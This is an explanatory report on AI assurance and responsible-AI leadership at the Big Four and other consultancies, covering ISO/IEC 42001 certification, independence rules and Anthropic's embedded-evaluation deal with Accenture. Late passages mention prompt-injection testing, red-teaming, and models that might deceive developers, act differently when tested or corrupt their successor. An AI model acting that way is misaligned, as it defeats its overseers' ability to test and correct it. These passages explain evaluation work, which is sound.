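# Who leads AI assurance and trustworthy AI at Deloitte, PwC, EY, KPMG and other consultancies

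## How AI assurance works and what a certificate shows

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system, or the organisation running it, and reporting a conclusion that others can rely on. Customers, regulators and investors want such conclusions because they can seldom inspect the system themselves. Sellers include the four largest accounting networks, known as the Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG), each of which is a group of legally separate national firms. Consultancies such as Accenture, McKinsey, BCG and Booz Allen Hamilton also work in the field. Many of these firms have a named leader for "trustworthy", "trusted" or "responsible" AI. AI assurance extended to the developers of the most advanced models in autumn 2026, when six companies promised to hire external auditors as part of a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord.

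### Why audit firms sell it

Accounting firms already made their living by checking companies' claims about themselves for outsiders. PwC Canada (2026) presented its new AI certification service as an extension of that work. It also cited its own survey, in which only 45% of Canadian chief executives said their organisations had formalised responsible AI and risk processes. The survey is weak evidence of need because PwC sells the service, and the firms' existing certification work probably better explains why they offer AI certification. PwC Canada's *Certification and Verification Services* range from quality management and workplace safety to information security and greenhouse gas figures. EY CertifyPoint, EY's certification body in Amsterdam, dates from 2002. Units like these can add AI to the standards they already certify, and much of the audit method carries over.

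EY CertifyPoint's *How can ISO certifications help you compete?* (2026) cites less disruption from customers' audits as a reason to get certified, presumably because one outside audit can replace many. KPMG Switzerland's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Build trust in AI* (2025) adds an advantage in tenders and readiness for the EU AI Act, but acknowledges that a standard does not replace the law.

The firms both advise on AI and provide assurance over it. An adviser helps a client design its AI policies and controls, and answers to the client. An assurer examines those controls and reports to outsiders. PwC sells this work as Assurance for AI and KPMG as Trusted AI Assurance. Auditors also use AI tools to check companies' accounts, but that does not show whether a client's AI is under control.

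### An engagement, step by step

An assurance engagement begins with deciding what to examine. For a hypothetical bank that uses an AI model to screen loan applications, the assurance firm could examine either the model or the bank's controls over it. These are different jobs, done by different staff. In this example, the bank chooses the controls.

The next step is to set the criteria the assessors will use. These have to be specific enough for two competent assessors to reach the same answer. "The bank uses AI fairly" is too vague, but "a loan officer reviews every refusal within five days" and "staff retest the model after each update" are specific enough.

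The assessors then collect evidence by checking a sample of refusals for the officer's sign-off, comparing the log of model updates with the record of retests, and interviewing the people involved. They use this evidence to form a conclusion, which accountants give at one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is the level of a financial audit, and the firm states that the claim holds in all important respects. Limited assurance involves less testing, and the firm states only that it found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. The report sets out the subject, the criteria, the date or period, and the conclusion for the people who intend to rely on it.

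A clean report would show that the bank did what it said it did, but it would not show whether the refusals were fair unless the criteria included a measure of fairness.

The bank could buy several forms of assurance. In an attestation, an independent accountant measures a claim against stated criteria and gives a conclusion, often under the international standard ISAE 3000. In certification, an outside body states that an organisation or product meets a published standard. A technical evaluation tests the system itself by giving it inputs and scoring the outputs. An embedded evaluator, who works inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, is well placed to do this.

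| | Attestation | Certification | Technical evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An independent accountant | A certification body, with or without accreditation | Testers, in-house or outside |
| What they examine | A claim by management, often about controls | An organisation or product, against a published standard | The behaviour of a model or product |
| What the reader gets | A report with an opinion, sometimes with the tests and exceptions | A certificate, usually a few pages long | Test results, such as failure rates |
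| Time covered | One date (type 1) or a period (type 2) | Typically three years, with yearly visits | The version under test |

Firms often sell these together. KPMG Switzerland offers an ISAE 3000 attestation alongside its certificates, and its later paper, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), has a separate chapter on model validation, which means confirming that a system works as intended. It is right to treat validation separately, because a company can have excellent paperwork and a bad model, or the reverse.

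### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Big Four most often advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which adopts the text word for word, defines a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. In practice, the system covers who is responsible for AI, what rules they follow, what records they keep and how they find and correct mistakes.

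The requirements sit in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4 has the organisation set the boundaries of its own system, and therefore of what the auditor will look at.
- Clause 5 makes top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6 covers planning. The organisation decides which risks it will accept, assesses its AI against that line, and studies the possible effects on individuals and society, foreseeable misuse included. It then chooses controls and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists them and justifies what it has put in and left out.
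- Clause 7 deals with resources, competence and documents.
- Clause 8 has the organisation carry out its plans and repeat the assessments at intervals.
- Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and reviews by top management.
- Clause 10 requires it to correct failures and deal with their causes.

Annex A adds 38 reference controls in nine groups. They include a channel for reporting concerns, a record of where data came from, event logs while a system is in use, and a plan for telling users about incidents. An organisation must compare its controls with this list but need not use every control on it.

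The standard's control on testing requires the organisation to define its measures for verifying and validating an AI system and to specify the criteria for using them. The company therefore chooses the tests and the pass mark, just as it decides which risks are acceptable. An auditor can fault it for not setting risk criteria or for ignoring the ones it set, but the standard sets no error rate or danger threshold that every model must meet.

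Put plainly, the certificate covers an organisation's processes within a stated scope. It does not show that a given model is safe.

A certificate still has some value. A company that cannot say what AI it runs, or who is responsible for it, should fail, and the standard requires companies to check whether their controls work. But two certified companies can run models of very different quality. In October 2025, Certiquality (2025), an Italian certifier, issued a certificate to EY S.p.A., EY's Italian firm. It lists 23 offices and business activities including auditing, strategic consulting and the mass digitisation of documents, but does not name any AI model.

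### Audits, renewals and the role of accreditation

EY CertifyPoint's *Certification approach and conditions* (2025) describes the usual process. After the client applies and signs an agreement on scope and fee, the auditors visit for stage 1, in which they examine the design of the management system and decide whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the system works in practice. The lead auditor and the certifier's director then review the findings, and the director decides whether to certify the client. The certificate typically lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, and a recertification audit starts the next cycle. EY CertifyPoint can suspend or withdraw a certificate if, for example, the client fails to correct a major fault by the deadline, postpones a surveillance audit or misuses the certification mark.

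ISO does not certify anyone itself, and anyone can set up as a certifier. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certificates, has written of worries about a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. The remedy is accreditation, which is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial enough to issue certificates. It is granted by national bodies such as the Standards Council of Canada, ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), written on behalf of the Canadian council, describes the arrangement as a chain that "checks the checkers".

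ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets rules for those bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. An auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. These are modest requirements for judging how a company controls a frontier model, although the team as a whole must cover the client's technical field. During a transition period, team leaders can substitute experience of three information security audits for experience of three AI management audits.

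Auditors' access to evidence is another weak point, but ISO/IEC 42006 has better rules for it. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything as confidential, including source code and raw data. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The certifier judges what is adequate, however, and auditors are not required to read the code. Every certificate must also state that it does not authorise product labelling.

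The Canadian council learned a similar lesson from its own trial, which assessed organisations and AI-enabled products on separate tracks before the standard came out. Sartoretto reports a key lesson that ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general and, in higher-risk settings, needs a companion scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, like those that food safety and forestry already have.

### KPMG as the audited party

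On 31 December 2025 KPMG (2025) announced that KPMG International had become the first of the Big Four's international entities to gain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Here KPMG was the one being audited, by Schellman, an accredited certifier. The claim is limited to international entities, which allows for the certificates that KPMG firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had.

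KPMG International coordinates the network and does not serve clients. Its certificate is therefore little evidence about the national firm a client hires, which is a separate legal entity and may or may not have its own certificate. The release suggests that member firms can use tools such as KPMG Workbench and aIQ Chat "knowing they meet internationally recognized standards". This is an overstatement, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation that manages such tools, not for the tools themselves.

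### PwC Canada as the certifier

Six weeks later PwC Canada announced that it would certify other organisations. In the headline of its release, it claimed a first "among the North American Big 4 firms". MHM Advisory, which is outside the Big Four, had become the first certifier accredited by the Standards Council of Canada by September 2025. PwC's claim may well be true within its limits, but Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026) reported it as a first for any Big Four firm. That is hard to reconcile with KPMG Switzerland's description of itself as one of the first accredited bodies to offer the certificate.

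PwC Canada sells certification and is itself accredited by the Standards Council of Canada, so the release is also wrong to refer to "ISO 42001 accreditation services". PwC's services page describes this correctly and names both the council and ISO/IEC 42006. The error matters because the system depends on keeping certifiers separate from the bodies that accredit them. The release also makes a bolder claim, that certification lets organisations "prove their AI is trustworthy", which, for the reasons above, it cannot do.

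Other Big Four units are harder to pin down:

- EY CertifyPoint lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its services and says that several national bodies accredit it. It does not say which of them, if any, covers this standard, and gives details of its accreditations on request.
- KPMG Switzerland has accreditation from the Swiss Accreditation Service as a certifier of management systems. Yet on the KPMG Switzerland page that sets out its standards one by one, many with the Swiss accreditation mark, ISO/IEC 42001 appears only as downloadable factsheets.
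- KPMG CERT, the German unit, does not include the AI standard among the management systems it certifies.

Of these units, only PwC Canada publicly names the body that accredits it for this standard. A buyer should ask the others for the accreditation certificate and its scope, because a firm can accurately call itself an "accredited certification body" even if its accreditation covers only other standards.

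### Testing a product

KPMG's American firm, KPMG LLP, has been through both kinds of check. It gained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2025. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it built, had been certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Agents carry out tasks with some autonomy, so their mistakes can have direct effects.

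This time the testers examined the product itself, running more than 900 technical tests. These covered invented facts, conversations in high-risk subject areas, unsafe content, and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. AIUC-1 groups its requirements under six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. The tests showed how this agent responded when someone tried to trick it, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether KPMG has a process for testing its agents. The AIUC-1 results are much closer to what most people mean when they ask whether an agent is safe.

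The announcement gives the number of tests, 900, but not the failure rate, the pass mark or how hard the tests were. An agent can also change after the test, with a new underlying model or new permissions, and a finding about one version is poor evidence about the next. AIUC also has a commercial interest, since it sells certification, auditing and insurance for agents. The insurance gives it a reason to care about real failures, if it covers the products it certifies, while the certification gives it a reason to keep customers happy. KPMG is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder spoke of "a broader assurance relationship" to come. None of this shows that the tests were easy, but it does mean that the results, if published, would be more useful than the certificate.

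### The independence rule

Suppose the bank hired a Big Four firm last year to design its AI controls, and the firm wrote the policy, chose the retesting schedule and drafted the procedure for reviewing refusals. Now a regulator wants outside assurance, and the bank turns to the same firm because it knows the system best. The firm would be assessing its own work. If its schedule retests the system too rarely, an honest firm would have to tell the bank that it had paid for a bad design.

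An assessor who reviews controls it designed faces what accountants call a self-review threat. Independence means freedom from such interests that could bias an assessor. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not give its ISO/IEC 42001 certification clients consultancy on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not recommend specific solutions. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses and point out during an audit that something could be better, as long as it does not say how to fix it.

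The firms apply the rule to each client separately, so they can sell both services, but not to the same client. PwC Canada's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification* page, for example, offers internal audits, gap analysis and system design under the heading "for non-PwC certified clients". EY CertifyPoint is a separate legal entity and will not certify areas where EY helped with implementation, but its auditors are EY advisers with experience of implementing these standards, according to its leaflet. The same person may therefore certify one company and help another prepare for certification by a different body.

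KPMG Switzerland is less clear. In its factsheet, the firm offers to support clients "across every step" of certification, including the design of a tailored management system, and on the same page presents itself as an accredited certifier. It notes in small print that some services may not be permitted for KPMG audit clients, but does not state that a client must choose between having KPMG design its system and having KPMG certify it.

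Even with all of these rules, a certifier has a financial interest in keeping its client, which pays the fees and can leave. PwC Canada advertises that switching a certificate to PwC is "easy and free", and EY CertifyPoint also invites transfers. A strict certifier therefore risks losing clients. Accreditation bodies are meant to keep certifiers from competing on leniency, but they oversee the certifiers and don't check each model. The bank can keep the first firm as its adviser but will have to hire a different one to check the controls.

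## AI leaders and frameworks at Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG

An "AI leader" at a Big Four firm may check clients' AI, write the firm's own rules for using AI, or bring AI tools into the firm's audits, and it is often unclear from the title which of these the person does. The table lists the main posts, with the latest date on which the firm or a host organisation showed each person in the job.

| Firm | Leader | Title | Remit | Last confirmed |
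|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Beena Ammanath | Executive Director, Global Deloitte AI Institute | Global | September 2026 |
| Deloitte | Scott Jermy | AI Assurance Market Offering Leader | US audit firm | June 2026 |
| Deloitte | Amod Bavare | Trustworthy AI Leader | US consulting firm | August 2025 |
| PwC | Jennifer Kosar | US AI Assurance Leader | US | November 2025 |
| PwC | Leigh Bates | UK and Global AI Risk Leader | UK and global | July 2025 |
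| EY | Cathy Cobey | Global Responsible AI Leader, Assurance | Global | March 2026 |
| EY | Richard Jackson | Global and Americas Assurance AI Leader; Americas Assurance Chief Technology Officer | Global and Americas | March 2026 |
| KPMG | Bryan McGowan | Global and US Trusted AI Leader | Global and US | June 2026 |

### Deloitte

Beena Ammanath came to trustworthy AI from industry rather than auditing. Her profile on Deloitte's US website lists experience at GE, Thomson Reuters, British Telecom and Bank of America. She also founded Humans For AI, a non-profit that works to make the AI field more diverse, and sits on the board of the World Economic Forum's Centre for Trustworthy Technology.

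It is less clear who now leads Deloitte's work on technology ethics. Ammanath used to lead it. ZDNET's *How Deloitte navigates ethics in the AI-driven workforce* introduced her as head of the Technology Trust Ethics practice, and she signed an earlier Deloitte report as "US Technology Trust Ethics Leader". In September 2026, her profile on Deloitte's American website said she led the Institute, the Deloitte AI Academy and the firm's AI Incubator, but didn't list ethics among her roles. The global version of Deloitte's *Beena Ammanath* still had her leading "Trustworthy Tech Ethics" at the end of August, but it is probably out of date, since it omits the Academy, the Incubator and her second book, *Zero Latency Leadership*.

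Neither profile names a successor. Deloitte tells clients to make clear who is accountable for their AI, but its *Ethical technology guiding principles* (2025), which apply to its own staff, leave oversight to "our senior executives".

Ammanath's first book, *Trustworthy AI*, is a guide for companies. According to Deloitte's summary when it came out, the book argues that trustworthy AI has six characteristics, and that the ways of achieving them must vary because organisations and uses differ so much. This is sensible advice for a company designing its controls, but less help to an assurer, who needs specific criteria.

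On its Belgian page *Trustworthy AI*, Deloitte predicts that global rules will eventually address the ethical concerns, and says the Institute's job is to bridge the gap until then. This is the firm's wording, not Ammanath's, and it does not specify what the rules should require.

The six characteristics match the Trustworthy AI framework that Deloitte launched in 2020. The firm has since split "responsible and accountable" in two, although the Belgian page still counts six. Ing Houw Tan, Assurance Leader at Deloitte Thailand, set out the current seven in The Nation's *Navigating the future* (2025):

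- **Fair and impartial:** the company finds and limits bias in the system's outputs.
- **Transparent and explainable:** people can understand how the system uses their data and reaches decisions.
- **Accountable:** policies state who answers for a decision, even if a vendor built the model.
- **Robust and reliable:** outputs are consistently dependable.
- **Private:** the company uses personal data only for its intended purpose.
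- **Safe and secure:** the company deals with cybersecurity risks and misuse.
- **Responsible:** leaders decide whether they should use AI for the task at all.

*Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI*, from Deloitte's British firm, turns the principles into questions. Some would be useful to the hypothetical bank with the loan model. For example, could an outside auditor judge from the bank's documents whether the model weighs the right factors, and do small changes in an application change the model's answer? Another question is whether the model's performance meets "desired thresholds", which the bank would have to set itself.

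Scott Jermy runs the AI assurance business at Deloitte & Touche LLP, the American audit firm. According to Deloitte's *Scott Jermy*, he started in banking and securitisation, then worked in governance and internal audit, and has most recently been expanding AI assurance to other regions. Deloitte's *Overcoming Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) places Amod Bavare in a consulting practice that builds cloud software, though his title sounds closer to the subject than Jermy's.

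In August 2026 Deloitte (2026) expanded Jermy's line of business under the name AI Controls and Assurance. The package includes risk assessments, model validation, redesigned controls, help with setting up AI governance, and outside assurance such as SOC reports, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls. Frank Milano, the US Assurance leader, said that Deloitte closes the gap between ambition and assurance by "assessing what their AI actually does". Some of the work fits that description, such as the British firm's independent model testing and its reviews of how a client's risk management works in practice.

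Much of what Deloitte sells as AI assurance helps clients prepare for independent evaluations. In a June announcement, Deloitte (2026) described preparatory services that "assess and advise on" controls, outputs, data integrity and model performance. In *Emerging Assurance*, Deloitte likewise offers both attestation and "readiness services".

Deloitte's American firm may also be preparing to issue certificates. Its job advertisement for an *AI Governance & Assurance Strategy Manager* requires experience of certification and surveillance audits, training in auditing AI management systems and at least a year of AI-related work. These requirements closely resemble those that ISO/IEC 42006 sets for a certifier's auditors. But an advertisement is weak evidence of a plan, and the same skills would help someone prepare clients for certification.

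### The Australian refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system that automates penalties in the country's welfare system. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field.

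Associated Press (2025) reported that Rudge found up to 20 errors, including references to research papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge considered the quotation more serious than the false references because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

A corrected version appeared in early October, with a disclosure that the writers had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. In it, Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The firm told Associated Press that it had resolved the matter with the client, and did not answer when asked whether AI had produced the errors. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had returned just over A$97,000. That is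 about 22% of the contract's original value. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, had called for a full refund.

Deloitte's checks had not caught that some of the evidence in the report was fictional. The department agreed that the substance of the report stood, so the recommendations may well have been sound, but people rely on an assurance report because of the evidence behind it. The department itself called the work an "independent assurance review", so the failure bears directly on Deloitte's AI assurance business, where the firm also promises clients that somebody has checked.

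The other three firms have had similar trouble. The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) describes four PwC reports from the Middle East with false footnotes, one of which linked to an address still tagged "chatgpt.com". KPMG had already pulled a report that made false claims about AI use at UBS and Britain's National Health Service, and EY had retracted a study. Deloitte had a second case, a $1.6 million health plan in Canada that cited papers that don't exist.

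The PwC reports were marketing rather than work for a paying client, which makes the problem less serious. They still suggest that a firm can have good AI principles and fail to apply them to the footnotes in its own reports. Paoli notes that the UK's Financial Reporting Council had already warned in June 2025 that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

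### PwC

At PwC, Jennifer Kosar leads AI assurance in the United States, and Leigh Bates leads on AI risk in the UK and globally.

In PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025), Kosar argues that companies have accepted responsible AI principles but now struggle to apply them. Kosar favours the "three lines of defense", a model that banks have long used for financial risk. The first line is the team that builds or runs an AI system, which has to do so responsibly. The second sets the rules and reviews the first team's work, and the third carries out periodic audits. For AI agents, Kosar expects companies to add built-in testing, real-time monitoring and automated controls.

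PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI in the United States on 3 June 2025 and called it "first-to-market". The firm offers an independent view of the integrity, robustness and fairness of a client's AI systems. It also examines the client's AI governance, the sources of its data, and whether its monitoring and testing are effective. Examining the testing can mean checking the client's tests without running new ones. The launch covered "independent assurance and other related services", so a buyer would have to ask which services end in a formal conclusion.

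Seven weeks later PwC UK (2025) launched a service under the same name and distinguished assurance from advisory work more clearly. Its formal assurance covers a client's controls over AI, under standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its advisory services, which the firm describes as distinct, test whether a model is accurate, fair and robust.

Under this division, PwC UK could give a formal conclusion that the bank's loan officers review every refusal within five days, but it would be acting as the bank's adviser if it tested whether the refusals are fair. A regulator who received only the formal report would learn about the reviews but might learn nothing about fairness, which is probably what the regulator cares about most. PwC UK deserves some credit for stating which work leads to a formal conclusion and which is advice.

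### EY

Cathy Cobey holds the EY post closest to AI assurance. An accountant with 30 years in technology risk, she leads the global team that updates EY's Responsible AI Framework as new kinds of AI appear. She also sits on technical committees that develop AI standards.

Richard Jackson's title is easily confused with hers. According to *Richard Jackson*, a profile on the site of NACD, the American association for company directors, he works mainly on using AI in EY's own audits, including an investment of more than $1 billion in audit technology. He also develops new services for clients.

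The same mixture appears in EY's 7 April announcement (EY, 2026). Nearly all of it concerns AI agents that EY is building into its audit platform, EY Canvas, for its auditors. The agents will reach 130,000 staff and 160,000 audit engagements, and EY expects them to support every stage of an audit by 2028. EY briefly mentions assurance over clients' AI, a suite of services "spanning AI diagnostics, governance, risk management, and controls" for audit and non-audit clients, but does not explain what evidence its staff would collect. It also cites nine principles of responsible AI without naming them.

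*Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world*, from EY's American firm, goes further, although much of it describes services the firm expects to emerge. An assurer might evaluate how a company built and tested a new AI system, or whether an AI vendor follows proper security and privacy practices. "Algorithmic audits" would assess whether a system produces reliable outcomes. For systems already in use, the assurer would look for drift, where a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data.

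EY says its assurance for new AI platforms includes both "helping to establish robust training and validation procedures" and independent verification of the same platforms. Doing both would create a self-review threat.

The article is more persuasive on agents. A chatbot's mistake may lead a person to make a bad decision, whereas an agent can make the bad decision itself. EY therefore wants assurance to include a framework for monitoring agents in real time and stopping bad decisions before they happen. Cobey also calls continuous monitoring by machines critical. Such monitoring is hard to fit into the reports that accountants know how to write, which cover one date or a past period. An assurer could attest that the monitoring worked from January to June, but the bank would still need someone to watch the agent in July.

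### KPMG

Bryan McGowan's title covers both KPMG's global organisation and its American firm. McGowan is the contact on KPMG's *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one*, which defines AI assurance as testing, examining evidence and reporting on "management process controls and claims regarding responsible use" of AI. As at PwC UK, the assurance report covers what management does and says.

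*The KPMG Trusted AI approach*, published in April 2026, sets out a framework with three broad principles: the firm's use of AI should be values-driven, human-centric and trustworthy (KPMG, 2026). Ten "ethical pillars" add detail: fairness, transparency, explainability, accountability, data, reliability, security, safety, privacy and sustainability. A global Trusted AI council established the principles and keeps them under review, but the document does not name the council's members.

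Some of the definitions are more useful than the labels. Transparency means telling people when they are dealing with AI, or when it generated content or influenced a decision. Explainability means giving a reason for the output that its audience can understand. The bank could meet the first requirement by telling applicants that a model screened them, but fail the second if nobody could say why it refused them. Sustainability includes a test that the system's purpose should warrant using AI.

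KPMG's American firm launched its assurance services in September 2025, with statements from both its head of audit, Christian Peo, and its head of advisory, Rob Fisher. As described by Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, the services include:

- risk assessments and tests of controls, along with hands-on statistical testing of AI systems
- model validation, which covers accuracy, assumptions and compliance with regulations
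- assessments of new or updated AI systems that could affect controls over financial reporting
- formal attestation against frameworks such as SOC, FedRAMP, SWIFT and HITRUST.

The frameworks in the last item mainly cover security and IT controls. FedRAMP, for example, is the American government's security programme for cloud services. A good result would be evidence that the bank's model runs on well-protected systems, but it would be little evidence that the model's decisions are right. The statistical testing and validation, which KPMG lists separately from attestation, are more relevant to whether the decisions are right.

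KPMG Singapore sells a different product, called Trusted AI Assurance. Its assessors examine governance, the AI systems themselves, regulatory compliance and security. *Trusted AI Assurance*, on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board, describes the product as "not a certification exercise or a compliance checklist". The assessors consider the organisation separately from its AI, because a company with good intentions can still run a bad system. They can also identify whether a particular system meets the requirements for use in another market, such as the European Union.

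KPMG adjusts the assessment to each client's sector and growth plans. This should make the findings more useful to the client's managers, but harder for an outsider to compare with another company's. The service also comes "coupled with consultancy guidance" from KPMG or its partners. KPMG may therefore be paid to fix weaknesses it finds, and could end up assessing its own advice if it returned the following year. The service seems closer to a thorough review for management than to assurance for outsiders.

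### How the principles compare

Deloitte and KPMG publish full lists of principles. For PwC, the table uses the examples Kosar gave at the launch of Assurance for AI, so a dash in that column means only that Kosar did not mention the subject.

| Subject | Deloitte | KPMG | PwC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fair and impartial | Fairness | Fairness |
| Openness | Transparent and explainable | Transparency; explainability | Transparency; explainability |
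| Who answers for decisions | Accountable | Accountability | – |
| Dependable results | Robust and reliable | Reliability | – |
| Personal data | Private | Privacy | Privacy |
| Harm and attack | Safe and secure | Safety; security | Safety |
| Wider effects | Responsible | Sustainability | – |
| Quality and lawful use of data | – | Data | – |

The firms' lists of principles are more similar than their lengths suggest. KPMG has ten principles partly because it separates items that Deloitte pairs, and Deloitte's British firm covers data quality under reliability and environmental impact under responsibility. The principles therefore give a buyer little basis for choosing between the firms.

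The lists also all lack a pass mark, which is a weakness. KPMG wants systems to perform "at the desired state of precision", Deloitte asks about desired thresholds, and EY's article refers to "defined performance thresholds" but does not state any. The omission is understandable, because an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be unacceptable in a cancer test. But the firms could publish thresholds for particular uses, and their frameworks and service descriptions do not include any.

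The service descriptions also don't include results from named clients. The closest example is *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models*, a case study of an unnamed client that Deloitte contributed to a British government collection. A financial company wanted to develop products with a supplier that had built a machine learning model, and the company's risk committee asked Deloitte to look at the model first. Deloitte used its own procedures to review the supplier's data, its modelling process and how the model produced outputs. The supplier gave full access to its documents and assigned someone to explain its controls.

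Deloitte found that the supplier had not documented those controls well and did not understand what records an assurance engagement needs. Deloitte did not give a formal assurance opinion because the client had not asked for one. It passed its findings to the client's approval process. The published case does not include the model's error rate or the committee's decision.

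## Responsible AI at Accenture, McKinsey and BCG

Accenture, McKinsey and BCG are consultancies, not accounting firms, so unlike the Big Four they do not sign attestation reports. Their responsible AI teams mostly help clients build and control AI. Accenture took on a very different job in September 2026, when Anthropic chose it to evaluate its Claude models while working inside Anthropic.

### Accenture's leaders

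Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist trained in political science, became Accenture's global lead for responsible AI in 2017. The following year her team introduced a tool for finding bias in clients' models. It searched the data for variables that could stand in for a sensitive attribute, such as postcode for ethnicity, and compared the model's error rates for different groups. It also showed users how much accuracy they would lose by reducing the bias. The tool might have shown the hypothetical bank that the loan model wrongly refused women more often than men, but the bank would still have had to decide how large a gap to accept and whether to tell anyone.

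Chowdhury left Accenture in 2020 and founded Parity, a company that audited algorithms. She then ran Twitter's machine learning ethics team until Elon Musk cut it in November 2022, and co-founded Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI models. In September 2026 she was chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC.

Accenture appointed Arnab Chakraborty as its first chief responsible AI officer on 14 May 2024 (Accenture, 2024). Chakraborty came from the firm's data and AI business and holds ten patents in machine learning. Accenture also announced plans to expand its services, including help with AI policies, risk assessments, tests of generative AI and training for boards. It introduced managed services too, in which Accenture staff monitor a client's AI systems and controls. These could be valuable to a company without the staff to watch its systems every day, but they are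 not independent assurance, since Accenture may well be monitoring controls it designed.

Accenture also describes how it governs its own AI. It added commitments on responsible AI to its code of ethics in 2017 and set up a firm-wide programme in 2022. Staff record where and why Accenture uses AI, rate each system's risk, act to reduce it, and keep monitoring the system after launch. These steps are sensible and resemble what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Accenture does not say in the announcement how many systems the programme has changed or stopped, and those figures would be better evidence that it works.

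Chakraborty works mainly with clients and partners, overseeing strategy, relations with senior executives, and research partnerships. In Leaders Magazine's *Responsible AI*, a 2025 interview, he says that 96% of leaders think managing AI risk should be a top priority, but only 2% of organisations have "fully operationalized" responsible AI. Accenture had cited the same 2% figure, from its own research, when it appointed him. Like PwC Canada in its survey, Accenture is estimating the need for a service it sells, and almost no company would meet a standard that includes the word "fully".

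Chakraborty is less specific about regulation. He calls fairness, transparency and accountability "non-negotiables" and compares AI to aviation, where countless safety checks come before take-off. The comparison supports more regulation than he asks for, because the law requires airlines to make those checks and government inspectors can ground a plane. Chakraborty makes businesses responsible for being transparent, and mentions regulation mainly as a source of "headaches" that well-run companies can reduce.

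He also discussed AI's effect on the workforce at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings with companies, unions and researchers. Leaders Magazine dates his appearance to 2024, but the Senate held these meetings in autumn 2023.

MWC Barcelona's speaker profile, *Arnab Chakraborty*, says that Chakraborty has since become co-chief executive of a data and AI joint venture between Accenture and Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, and moved from Chicago to Melbourne. The profile still gives his Accenture title, but it is undated. The 2025 interview is therefore the latest firm evidence that he held that post, and he is best treated as its last known holder. If he still has both jobs, he oversees Accenture's work on responsible AI while running an AI business, so he is not an independent check on that business.

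### The agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the agreement on 18 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already promised in an essay to embed evaluators at the company. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing it, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic expects evaluators to use this access to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, find risks it has overlooked and report incidents.

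Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model could do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt the model that will replace it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right, because testers who arrive just before release cannot learn much about what happened in the preceding months.

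Accenture's work for Anthropic will include:

- **Model evaluation:** testers set the model tasks and score what it can do, including things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.
- **Red-teaming:** testers play the part of an attacker and try to make the model misbehave.
- **Alignment assessment:** testers look for signs that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, or deceives them.
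- **Safeguard tests:** testers check whether the protections against misuse, such as filters and refusals, hold up under pressure.

Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, all four examine the models themselves.

Faculty, which Anthropic calls Accenture's "specialist AI business", leads the work. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a British AI company with experience of safety research, in January 2026. Its co-founder Marc Warner, then chief executive, was due to become Accenture's chief technology officer. Faculty is the obvious part of Accenture to lead because few consultants have the skills to test a frontier model for deception.

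Anthropic says it chose Accenture for the firm's understanding of how businesses use AI in practice (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*). That understanding should help Accenture foresee how a model might fail in a bank or a hospital, but it is less relevant to judging whether a model would sabotage its successor.

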